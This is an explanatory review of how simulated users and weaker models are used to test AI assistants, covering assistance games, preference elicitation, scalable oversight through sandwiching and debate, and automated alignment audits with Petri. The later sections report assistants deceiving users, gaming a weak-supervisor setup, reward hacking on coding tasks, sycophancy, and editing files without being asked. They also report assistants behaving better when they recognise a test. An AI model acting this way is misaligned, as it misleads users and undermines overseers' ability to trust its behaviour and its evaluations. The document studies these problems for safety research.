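Laidlaw and colleagues studied assistance games in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. A correct change to a block earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The researchers needed a simulated builder to train an assistant, so they compared eight candidates with 18 recorded sessions by five people. The table shows three of the eight candidates; a lower prediction error means that a candidate better predicted what people did when they built alone.

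| Builder | How it chooses actions | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Plans to earn the most reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | Copies the recorded players | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Combined (piKL) | Plans, but favours human-like actions | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 25% | 95% |

The imitator predicted single actions best, but it built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose the combined builder, which predicted nearly as well and built at about the same speed as people.

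With this simulated partner, their assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced them only to 241. The first assistant had an advantage because it had trained with the same simulated builder, so the researchers also ran a study with real people. Participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone.

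The simulation therefore ranked the two assistants correctly, but the gap between them was large. In addition, a simulated builder only has to move and place blocks, whereas a simulated traveller has to decide what to reveal and what to believe.

### Chat messages as moves in the game

Laidlaw and colleagues propose turning conversations into the same kind of game. Each chat message is an action, and the situation is everything written so far. The hidden goals come from a large collection of task descriptions. One language model, perhaps with extra training on real chats, receives a description, plays the person, and decides when the conversation ends. Another language model then uses the description to judge whether the assistant completed the task. They suggest this as a future way to train assistants and did not build it, but it can also be used as a test. τ-bench already works similarly,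 except that a fixed program judges the result.

The test uses a separate judge so that the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person. Training on human ratings can reward failures that people don't notice, like the one that left the traveller without her Friday seat. In a programming version, the goal is for the finished code to pass a set of tests, some of which the person doesn't see, so the assistant has a reason to fix errors the person would never notice.

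Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the assistant would have less incentive to deceive, and they assume a judge as capable as the assistant. A judge that reads only the chat may accept an assistant's false report of a new booking, so the judge also needs access to the airline's database. If the same model plays both the person and the judge, the two may share an error that the assistant can exploit.

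Even a judge that never made mistakes would reward some deception. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the traveller that only one Friday seat is left, and she rushes to agree to pay the 35 dollars. She gets the seat she wanted within her budget, so a judge that only checks whether the task is complete gives full marks. Separating the two roles removes the reward for lies that hide a failure, but not for lies that help the assistant succeed, so a test of honesty has to score honesty as well as the outcome.

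The assistant might also learn the goal through a trick, such as asking the simulated person to repeat its instructions. The judge would see a completed task, but the trick wouldn't work on a real traveller, who has no instructions to repeat. Small changes to the reward can matter too. When an early training method did badly in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

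### Articles, email addresses and stolen bread

To check whether simulated people are good enough for comparing ways of asking questions, researchers can repeat the comparison with real people. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They studied three kinds of preference: which online articles someone would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

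The 388 participants spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences. In some groups, GPT-4 asked them open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for them to judge. Others wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. All participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of each answer from what they had written earlier. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the participant answered "no", its score for that case was 0.2.

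The researchers also wanted to reward methods that learned quickly. They therefore tracked how much the average score, $p$, had improved after each minute and measured the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{area} = \int_0^5 \big[p(t) - p(0)\big]\,dt$$

For example, a method that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6 at a steady rate over five minutes has an area of 0.25. One that reaches 0.6 after the first minute and stays there has an area of 0.45, although both end at the same score. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions for all three kinds of preference, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions.

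The researchers then had GPT-4 play the participants. The simulated conversations had no realistic timing, so the researchers measured effort by the number of turns, up to five, and recalculated the human results in the same way. For articles and email addresses, the methods that worked better with simulated people generally worked better with real ones. For moral questions, the simulated results did not predict the human results. The researchers compared at most six methods for articles and four for each of the other two tasks, so these patterns are based on very few data points.

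The difference may come from the instructions for the simulated people. For email addresses, GPT-4 received a formal pattern that determines whether an address is valid. For articles, it received a short biography, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For moral questions, it received an ethical outlook, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. Li, Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a single description may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning.

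The participants' answers support this explanation. One thought it acceptable to steal bread to feed a family but not to get back at the company that made it. Another approved of stealing for a starving child but objected to stealing from a closed shop because of the damage. One question about principles might reveal most of what a simulated utilitarian thinks, but these participants revealed their views case by case. A simulation could therefore overrate general questions and underrate specific ones.

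But real people don't follow formal patterns for email addresses. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The simulation still predicted which methods would work better, so a simulator can be useful for comparing methods even if it is more consistent than a person. This may have worked because the pattern covered the features people cared about, such as length and special characters.

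GPT-4 also asked the questions, answered them and predicted the final judgements. It may have predicted the judgements of a marathon-running surgeon it was simulating more accurately than it would have predicted a real one's. That could raise every method's score without changing the ranking, so agreement about the ranking doesn't show that the scores are right.

### When both sides are models

Learning someone's preferences is only part of helping them decide. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on three tasks that require two or more parties to combine what they know. In the planning task, the user has preferences about what to see in a city, and the assistant has a database of places. The score runs from 0 for the worst possible itinerary to 1 for the best. Pairs of people set the standard for comparison:

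| Task | Average score of human pairs | Dialogues | Average messages | Average words | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning reviewers to papers | About 90% | 134 | 18.4 | 169 | 8 min 9 s |
| Planning a visit to a city | About 90% | 114 | 9.0 | 142 | 10 min 56 s |
| Coordinating a group's flights | Nearly 100% | 162 | 10.9 | 119 | 7 min 15 s |

The researchers then had GPT-3 play the assistant in 77 dialogues with 13 people. These dialogues were longer than those between human pairs but scored lower. When GPT-3 played both sides (self-play), the dialogues were even longer and the scores even lower. Lin and colleagues suggest that human partners made up for some of the assistant's failures, for example by volunteering information. Self-play therefore underestimated how well people would do with this assistant, because the simulated user could also cause a poor result. GPT-3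 is now several generations old, so we can't infer from these results how large the differences would be with current assistants.

To find out where the dialogues went wrong, Lin and colleagues also tried prompted self-play, in which two models continue a recorded human dialogue. They gave the models the first 50% of a dialogue, the first 75%, or everything except the final proposal. In the last condition, the people have already asked and answered all the questions, so any shortfall must come from how the assistant uses the information.

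In the planning task, scores rose as the models received more of the human dialogue, which suggests that the models were poor at gathering information. Even when they received all of the dialogue except the final proposal, they scored well below human pairs. In the reviewer task, they failed in every condition because they couldn't combine the information into a good set of assignments. In the flight task, they did much better than random choice, but more human dialogue did not help. A researcher who looked only at the final scores might have concluded that the assistant needed to ask better questions in all three tasks.

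The recorded openings also made the test less like a free conversation. The researchers told the models to finish at about the length of the original dialogue, so the results can't show whether an assistant can detect when it has learned enough.

### Preferences about how to receive help

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants adapt to how a user wants to work with them. Of two travellers who want the same seat, for example, one may want to approve every step while the other wants as few messages as possible. The paper defines 31 preference settings, covering things like how often an assistant asks for confirmation and how it handles errors. GPT-4.1 plays a user with one of these settings and has to show the preference through its behaviour without stating it. A user who prefers a fast pace, for instance, might give the whole task in one short message.

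The study tested four assistants, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with and without an earlier conversation that hinted at the user's preference and an instruction to infer the preference from it. Language models judged how well each assistant's behaviour matched the preference. With both the conversation and the instruction, the average score rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5, or 18.5%, and ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6%. The score for matching the preference rose by 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash but only 4.1% for Kimi K2.

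These gains show that assistants can use a record of past behaviour, but are weaker evidence that they learn during a conversation. The two conditions differed in the instruction as well as the history, so part of the gain may come from telling the assistant to pay attention to preferences.

Five volunteers checked the model judges by rating 20 of the conversations. Their ratings of how well the assistant matched the preference correlated with the models' ratings at 0.75. This supports the judges' ratings but not the realism of the simulated users, because the volunteers didn't talk to the assistants or check whether real people with the same preferences would behave as the simulated users did. The researchers also decided in advance which actions suit each preference, but a real user who likes frequent confirmation may tire of it by the tenth request. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge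 that their simulated users may not capture the full variety of human behaviour and that combinations of conflicting preferences need further work.

### People who don't know what they want yet

All these simulated people have settled preferences from the start, even if they don't state them. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) object in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that real people often begin with only a vague goal and work it out as they go. They argue that assistants carry out requests before people have thought them through. For example, someone who asks for an essay may receive a polished draft before deciding what to argue.

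Their criticism applies to assistance games and training methods that use simulated users, because both assume that the person knows what they want and the assistant only has to discover it. They tried two such methods on examples from writing, education and advice. One often produced a finished answer too early, and the other tended to ask generic questions. This was a qualitative check, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The study of articles and moral questions provides some independent support. Participants who wrote descriptions rated how fully they had covered their preferences, and the average rating fell after they saw the test cases, from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral questions.

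A simulator with a fixed goal makes direct questions look more useful than they are. Suppose a traveller asks to move her flight to Friday because she has a meeting on Thursday afternoon, and hasn't considered flying on Thursday night. A good assistant asks why she wants to change and suggests the night flight, which she then prefers. A simulator instructed to get a Friday seat rejects the suggestion. It also can't show when an early suggestion has distorted her thinking, because it compares every offer with the same instructions.

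Letting the goal change creates a scoring problem. Let $g_0$ be what she wants at the start and $g_T$ what she wants at the end. Scoring the conversation by $R(x, g_0)$ penalises an assistant that helped her find a better option, while scoring it by $R(x, g_T)$ rewards one that talked her into wanting whatever was easiest to provide. Reporting both scores shows when they disagree, but deciding which to trust requires another standard, such as whether she would approve of the change with full information.

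*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the game's single fixed goal with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", decide on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then add that it must contain no dairy. The assistant uses a language model to propose possible goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest. Its reward is the number of current goals it has satisfied. This describes the shopper better, but it doesn't solve the scoring problem, because an assistant could raise its reward by persuading her to adopt extra goals that are easy to meet.

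A simulated person can also be designed to recognise a good offer without being able to describe it beforehand. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' planning task, the user received only rough verbal descriptions of their preferences but saw an exact score for each itinerary the assistant proposed. An assistant can then learn by making suggestions as well as by asking questions. Because the preferences are still fixed, this design doesn't represent someone who hasn't yet formed a preference.

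Jo and colleagues want assistants to work out how far a person has got with a task before deciding how to help. If the person were still deciding what to argue, the assistant would offer questions or possible angles, and it would write a draft only once there was an outline. It would have to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking for more information. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that this could frustrate people who just want a quick answer, and that overriding that wish risks paternalism.

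They also propose measuring premature execution, meaning that an assistant does the work before the person has decided what they want:

$$M_{\text{prem}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(1 - c_t)\,B_{t \to T}$$

Here $e_t$ is how firmly the assistant commits to a particular result at turn $t$, $c_t$ is how clear the person's goal is, and $B_{t \to T}$ is the amount of revision that follows. If an assistant writes a nearly complete essay ($e = 0.9$) for someone with a vague goal ($c = 0.2$), and the essay then takes 10 minutes to revise, that turn adds $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2$. For someone with a clear goal ($c = 0.9$), the same essay and revision time would add only 0.9.

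A second measure compares the final result with the assistant's early suggestions to detect whether those suggestions anchored the person's thinking. But high similarity is ambiguous, because the first suggestion may simply have been good. Jo and colleagues want tests based on open-ended tasks from real use, with simulated people who differ in uncertainty and patience as well as preferences. They leave making these simulated people consistent and realistic to future research.

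Their third measure, false satisfaction, is how much a person's satisfaction falls between the end of the conversation and a later date. They note that the follow-up data it needs are rarely available. A simulator can produce a second rating at any time, but nothing has happened to the simulated traveller since the first rating except what the researcher writes into her instructions.

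## Can a weaker model stand in for a human supervisor?

The traveller knows what she wants better than the assistant does, but the assistant knows more about fare rules. If it falsely told her that cancelling would cost her the 210 dollars, she could not easily find out. Developers face the same problem when they rate a model's answers on subjects they don't know well. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising a model that should keep working as the model comes to know more than its supervisors.

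Such methods are hard to test because someone has to know the right answers to tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writing. The experts only check the results at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) repeats Cotra's example of people with no medical training who try to make a model give only sound medical advice. If doctors keep finding that a method worked, there is some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can check.

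The model being supervised has to be capable of the task but unreliable at it. Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned on a task if it does badly when simply asked to do it but could do well with better prompts or modest extra training.

### Two question sets and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of the design. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

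One set of questions came from MMLU, the exam benchmark that Chang and colleagues later used. The other came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. Participants therefore lacked the knowledge to answer the MMLU questions and the time to read the QuALITY stories in full.

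Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They saw the question, four possible answers and a chat window. The model had the story but not the question, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could restart the conversation, which cleared the model's memory but left the earlier messages on their screen.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
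|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

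The model also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On the MMLU questions where confidence in the combined vote was highest, the vote was wrong 19% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. A real supervisor would have to decide without those answers whether a method was reliable enough.

The table leaves out one participant from each group of five. Working alone, these two scored 84% and 89%, better than the model, so they weren't the non-experts the design requires. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

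### Replacing the non-experts with a model

Artificial sandwiching gives the non-experts' job to a weaker model, which cuts the time it takes to try a new method from weeks to hours. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the supervisor is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four games in which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. However, the results are informative about people only if two conditions hold.

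A weaker model can stand in for a human supervisor only if it lacks knowledge in roughly the way a person does. Researchers can hide a text from the model, limit how much it can read at once, or use a smaller model. Hiding a text resembles the five-minute limit, because in both cases the supervisor knows what is missing and can ask about it. A smaller model is less like a layperson, because it may have read the same medical articles as the larger model but retained less, and it may be worse at noticing contradictions. If it is too weak to follow an argument, researchers can learn little from its failures about people who can follow it.

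The strong model must also have some reason to mislead. If both models are trying to give the right answer, the weak one does best by passing the question to the strong one and accepting its reply, so the experiment would favour blind trust. Researchers can instruct the strong model to argue for a wrong answer, but this only suits methods built around open conflict. They can also sabotage its advice by a known amount. For example, a strong chess program could advise a weak player but suggest a random move one time in ten. However, filtering out random errors is an ordinary statistical problem, and it isn't clear that solving it would teach much about alignment. A program trained to suggest subtly losing moves would better imitate an adviser with its own aims.

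A method can also score well by ignoring the weak supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's answers, with the weak model standing in for people. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant that it did as well as it could. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It told the strong model to give that answer without using the weak model, so Anthropic disqualified the method. The best permitted method scored 0.97 with two small models, compared with 0.23 for methods that human researchers had tuned, but it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspects that this was due to the limits of the early trial. Still, since the method may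 not work with other models, we can't assume that it would work with human supervisors.

Another objection is that artificial sandwiching can leave out the most interesting part of the original problem, getting a person's goals into the model. A weak model that picks between two answers has no goals to pass on. Researchers could give it a hidden goal, like the simulated traveller's, and check whether the strong model comes to pursue it. Either way, the aim is to find methods worth trying with people, so the ranking of the methods again matters more than their scores.

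### Debates in front of people and models

Most of the evidence comes from studies of debate, a method in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Its supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it.

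Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy with human and model judges. Each question came from QuALITY and had two possible answers. Only the debaters and consultants could read the story the question was about, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in it. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 people after training, made 953 judgements on a final set of 47 questions.

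| Help given to the judge | People | Model judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

People and models ranked the three conditions in the same order. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both, but consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and only 6 for models. A researcher with only model judges would have correctly chosen debate but put its advantage over consultancy at 22 points instead of 10.

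Model and human judges also had different weaknesses. Models favoured longer arguments, sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, and often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Khan and colleagues found that people showed little of this position bias when judging with a debate or a consultant. People judging debates were underconfident, and keeping only the verdicts in which they were at least 75% confident raised accuracy to 94% while retaining 65% of the questions. Models were overconfident, and their confidence is less useful for deciding which verdicts to trust.

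In these experiments, the judge lacked only access to the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested judges that were worse at reasoning or knew less. It used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions each. The study had no human participants. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

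Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. In the text tasks without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone. The large gain from debate with QuALITY may therefore depend on hiding the article from the judge.

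Kenton and colleagues suspect that model judges may understate the value of debate, because developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge arguments. They recommend comparing the results with those from human judges.

### Newer studies with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o as a consultant or as two debaters. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

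When GPT-4o judged the debates itself, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people. Despite this similar accuracy, it gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges who were each right on about 70% of claims would agree about 58% of the time even if their errors were independent.

Rahman and colleagues also gave the model judges the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. After debate, this raised the models' accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but their agreement with people was 66.1%, no better than before. In consultancy, it raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Such descriptions may therefore make a simulated judge more human-like in one test but only more accurate in another. GPT-4o was also judging copies of itself, so this wasn't a test of a weaker supervisor.

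In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, without any private text. Across five experiments with 507 people, the researchers arranged for about half to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Consultancy again failed to help, while debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is an improvement but still too low for reliable supervision.

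The model judges did not show the same benefit from debate as people did. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they did not meet the first condition for artificial sandwiching. Carro and colleagues tried to fix this by giving models false initial beliefs, but in most settings debate still did not produce gains like those seen in people.

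The newer studies support using model judges to compare debate with consultancy, since the method that works better for model judges has usually worked better for people too. The studies give much less support for using model judges to decide whether debate is better than no help at all. A researcher who had tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have dropped a method that helps people.

### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

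Weak and strong models often learn from much of the same text, so they may share the same errors. Suppose both learned from travel websites that basic economy tickets are never refundable. The strong model would repeat this and the weak model would approve it, but a human supervisor who had once received a refund for such a ticket would object.

Two supervisors can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how many of the strong model's errors they catch. The table shows an invented case in which the strong model gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong.

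| | Person | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 20 questions the strong model gets wrong | 6 | 16 |
| Errors on the other 80 questions | 24 | 14 |
| Total errors | 30 | 30 |
| Strong model's errors the supervisor could catch | 14 | 4 |

A test that measured only the supervisors' own accuracy would treat them as interchangeable.

Debates and consultancies with assigned answers mostly miss the problem of shared errors, because the strong model argues for a wrong answer on instruction, not by mistake. Kenton and colleagues also studied consultancies in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges were worse at spotting wrong answers the consultant had chosen than wrong answers it had been assigned. The researchers suggest that the questions were harder, which is plausible, but shared errors would produce the same pattern. They also noticed that judges from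 the Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, and speculate that models prefer arguments from their own family.

Adding more model judges should help little if they share errors. By the formula for repeated conversations with the same person, seven judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found only small gains from juries of highly correlated model judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of weighted votes by groups of people rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate, while no way of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. This is consistent with shared errors, but the models' high starting accuracy also left less room for improvement.

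People's errors aren't independent of models' errors either, since models learn from what people write. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that the human judge and GPT-4o were both wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of that overlap probably comes from claims that are hard for anyone.

Researchers can measure the problem directly by having the strong model, the weak model and a group of people each answer every question alone before supervision begins. They can then count how often each supervisor gets a question wrong that the strong model also gets wrong. If this happens much more often with the weak model than with the people, tests with the weak model will probably understate how many of the strong model's honest mistakes people would catch.

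## Can simulated users reveal how an assistant would harm or mislead people?

If an assistant falsely tells the traveller that cancelling would cost her the 210 dollars, the message is just as false when she is simulated. But a simulation alone can't show whether a real traveller would believe it and pay for the upgrade.

Simulated users can therefore provide direct evidence that an assistant flatters, deceives or encourages a false belief, because these are facts about what the assistant wrote. An effect on people is a difference between groups of people:

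$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{talked to the assistant}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{had a neutral conversation}]$$

Here $Y$ is something the researcher measures in a person afterwards, such as a belief, a payment or how much they depend on the assistant. A simulator can produce a number for $Y$, but no real person's beliefs or finances have changed.

One transcript is enough to show that an assistant can mislead a user, but tests with simulated users may not show how often it misleads real ones. That depends partly on how often users write messages that lead to misleading replies, and simulated users may write such messages far more or less often than real users do.

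### How an automated audit works

τ-bench's designers wrote every task and its correct outcome in advance. Researchers looking for harmful behaviour often don't know where it will turn up, so they have a language model improvise the situations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for doing this. An audit with it has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. For the flight example, it could ask for a customer who wrongly believes her fare is non-refundable and an assistant with a sales target for upgrades.
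2. The auditor, a language model, turns the seed instruction into a scenario. It writes everything the assistant will see except the assistant's own replies, including the airline's instructions, the customer's messages and the results of any tool calls.
3. The assistant under test replies, and the auditor decides what happens next. It can normally also return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
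4. A judge, another language model, reads the transcript and scores it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists 38 built-in dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10 with a justification that cites specific messages. One of them is unprompted sycophancy, meaning that the assistant flatters or panders to the user without any pressure to do so.

In the first release of its testing tool Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

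The auditor tries to elicit bad behaviour, so a high score shows that the assistant is capable of it, but not how common it is in ordinary use. A researcher can read the transcript to see how the behaviour came about. A low score is harder to interpret, because the assistant may be honest, the auditor may have built a poor scenario, or the assistant may have realised that the customer was fake.

### When the assistant recognises the test

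Evaluation awareness can hide the behaviour that an audit is meant to find. Suppose an assistant would mislead 10% of real travellers but misleads nobody when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the simulated travellers as simulated, the audit will find misleading statements in only 2% of conversations. Evaluation awareness also distorts comparisons between assistants, because if two are equally dishonest, the one that is better at spotting tests will look safer.

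Researchers measure the problem in two ways. They can count how often an assistant says, in its reply or its visible reasoning, that the situation looks like a test. This count misses any suspicion the assistant doesn't state. They can also show a model an audit transcript and a real one and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

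In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this rate by revising everything the auditor writes. Before each turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the assistant under test criticises whatever sounds like a test in each draft, and the auditor rewrites it. This happens twice. The copy then compares the rewritten drafts in pairs to choose the one most like real use, which goes into the conversation. The table shows the realism win rates from 149 seed instructions, measured against 20 real chats.

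| Assistant under test | Ordinary Petri audit | With critique and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The assistants also voiced suspicion less often, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. The win rate alone could be misleading because a copy of the assistant chose the most realistic drafts and the same model then judged the finished transcripts. The win rate may therefore partly reflect drafts chosen to suit the judge. The suspicion results avoid this problem because other models scored them. Even so, the assistants could still pick out most of the audits, and the win rate of 6% or 7% was far below 50%.

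The more realistic audits also found different behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. In the ordinary audits, the harm was stated openly and the model refused. Both Claude models tended to abandon their assessment when a sympathetic user pushed back once. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell, mainly because the realistic scenarios no longer contained the blunt requests and dramatic discoveries that had triggered that behaviour.

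The rewritten audits were more realistic but followed their seed instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, whose score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount of computing for a longer search, with 235 auditor turns across several branches instead of 30 turns in one. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the rewritten audits but was much less realistic. A researcher who wants to know whether a failure is possible might reasonably prefer the longer search, at least while assistants rarely behave well just because they suspect a test.

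### What the auditor has in front of it

An auditor can also take realistic details from existing material, such as a company's software. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave some auditors a real codebase for inspiration and others transcripts of the assistant taking a related benchmark. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the coding assistants under test were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers ran about 20 audits for each combination, and three other models scored each audit from 1 to 10.

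The extra material had a large effect on scores for reward hacking, in which an assistant cheats on an impossible coding task. With Grok as auditor, the codebase lowered Grok's score from 4.8 to 1.3 and DeepSeek's from 3.9 to 1.8. With GPT-5.6 as auditor, the scores were already too low to fall much. The benchmark transcripts raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But auditors that received only the benchmark's abstract, a paragraph describing what it tests, produced most of this increase. They apparently learned more from the description of the test than from examples of the assistant cheating on it. When Slater and colleagues tested the same behaviour with seed instructions from another study, the transcripts no longer affected these judges' scores.

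It isn't clear whether the codebase made the audits better or worse. It may have limited the auditor to a scenario that offered fewer chances to cheat. Alternatively, assistants may cheat less in realistic settings, in which case the lower scores are closer to how they behave in use. In the two pairings where the codebase lowered the scores, the audits also became more realistic, according to the judges, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

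Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, but individual comparisons changed a lot. GPT-5.6's audits gave DeepSeek a score of 5.7 and Grok 3.4 without extra material, but 4.1 and 5.0 with the codebase. The second difference is small enough to be chance, but someone who had run only one of these versions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which assistant is more sycophantic. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot study.

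### Continuing a real conversation

An auditor can take over a real conversation partway through instead of simulating one from the start. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) did this with 100 public sessions in which programmers worked with Claude Code. For each session and seed instruction, a language model chose a natural place to cut the session. The auditor read everything up to the cut, then wrote the programmer's next messages and the tool results for up to three exchanges. The judge read the whole transcript but scored only what the new assistant did after the cut.

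An assistant is overeager when it does more than the user authorised. In one scenario testing for this, the simulated programmer asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A person who checked ten of these audits disagreed with the judge about three, all of them edits to comments or documents that didn't affect the program. The rates may therefore include some minor edits.

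Lim and Neo measured realism on 90 audits from ten of the sessions. The continued conversations had a win rate of 42% against a separate set of real sessions, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits the auditor invented from scratch. These figures aren't comparable with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used a different judge and different real transcripts. A scan of all 900 audits found that assistants raised the possibility of being in a test five times and never stated outright that they were in one. The same scan flagged one of the 100 unaltered sessions.

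The gentler approach sometimes failed to present the temptation it was meant to test. One scenario was supposed to tempt the assistant to use a colleague's login, but in some audits the assistant never came across the login, so its good behaviour there is little evidence that it would resist the temptation. The original assistant, which wrote the earlier replies, was also always a Claude model. The assistants under test were always other models, so they may have noticed that the replies weren't their own.

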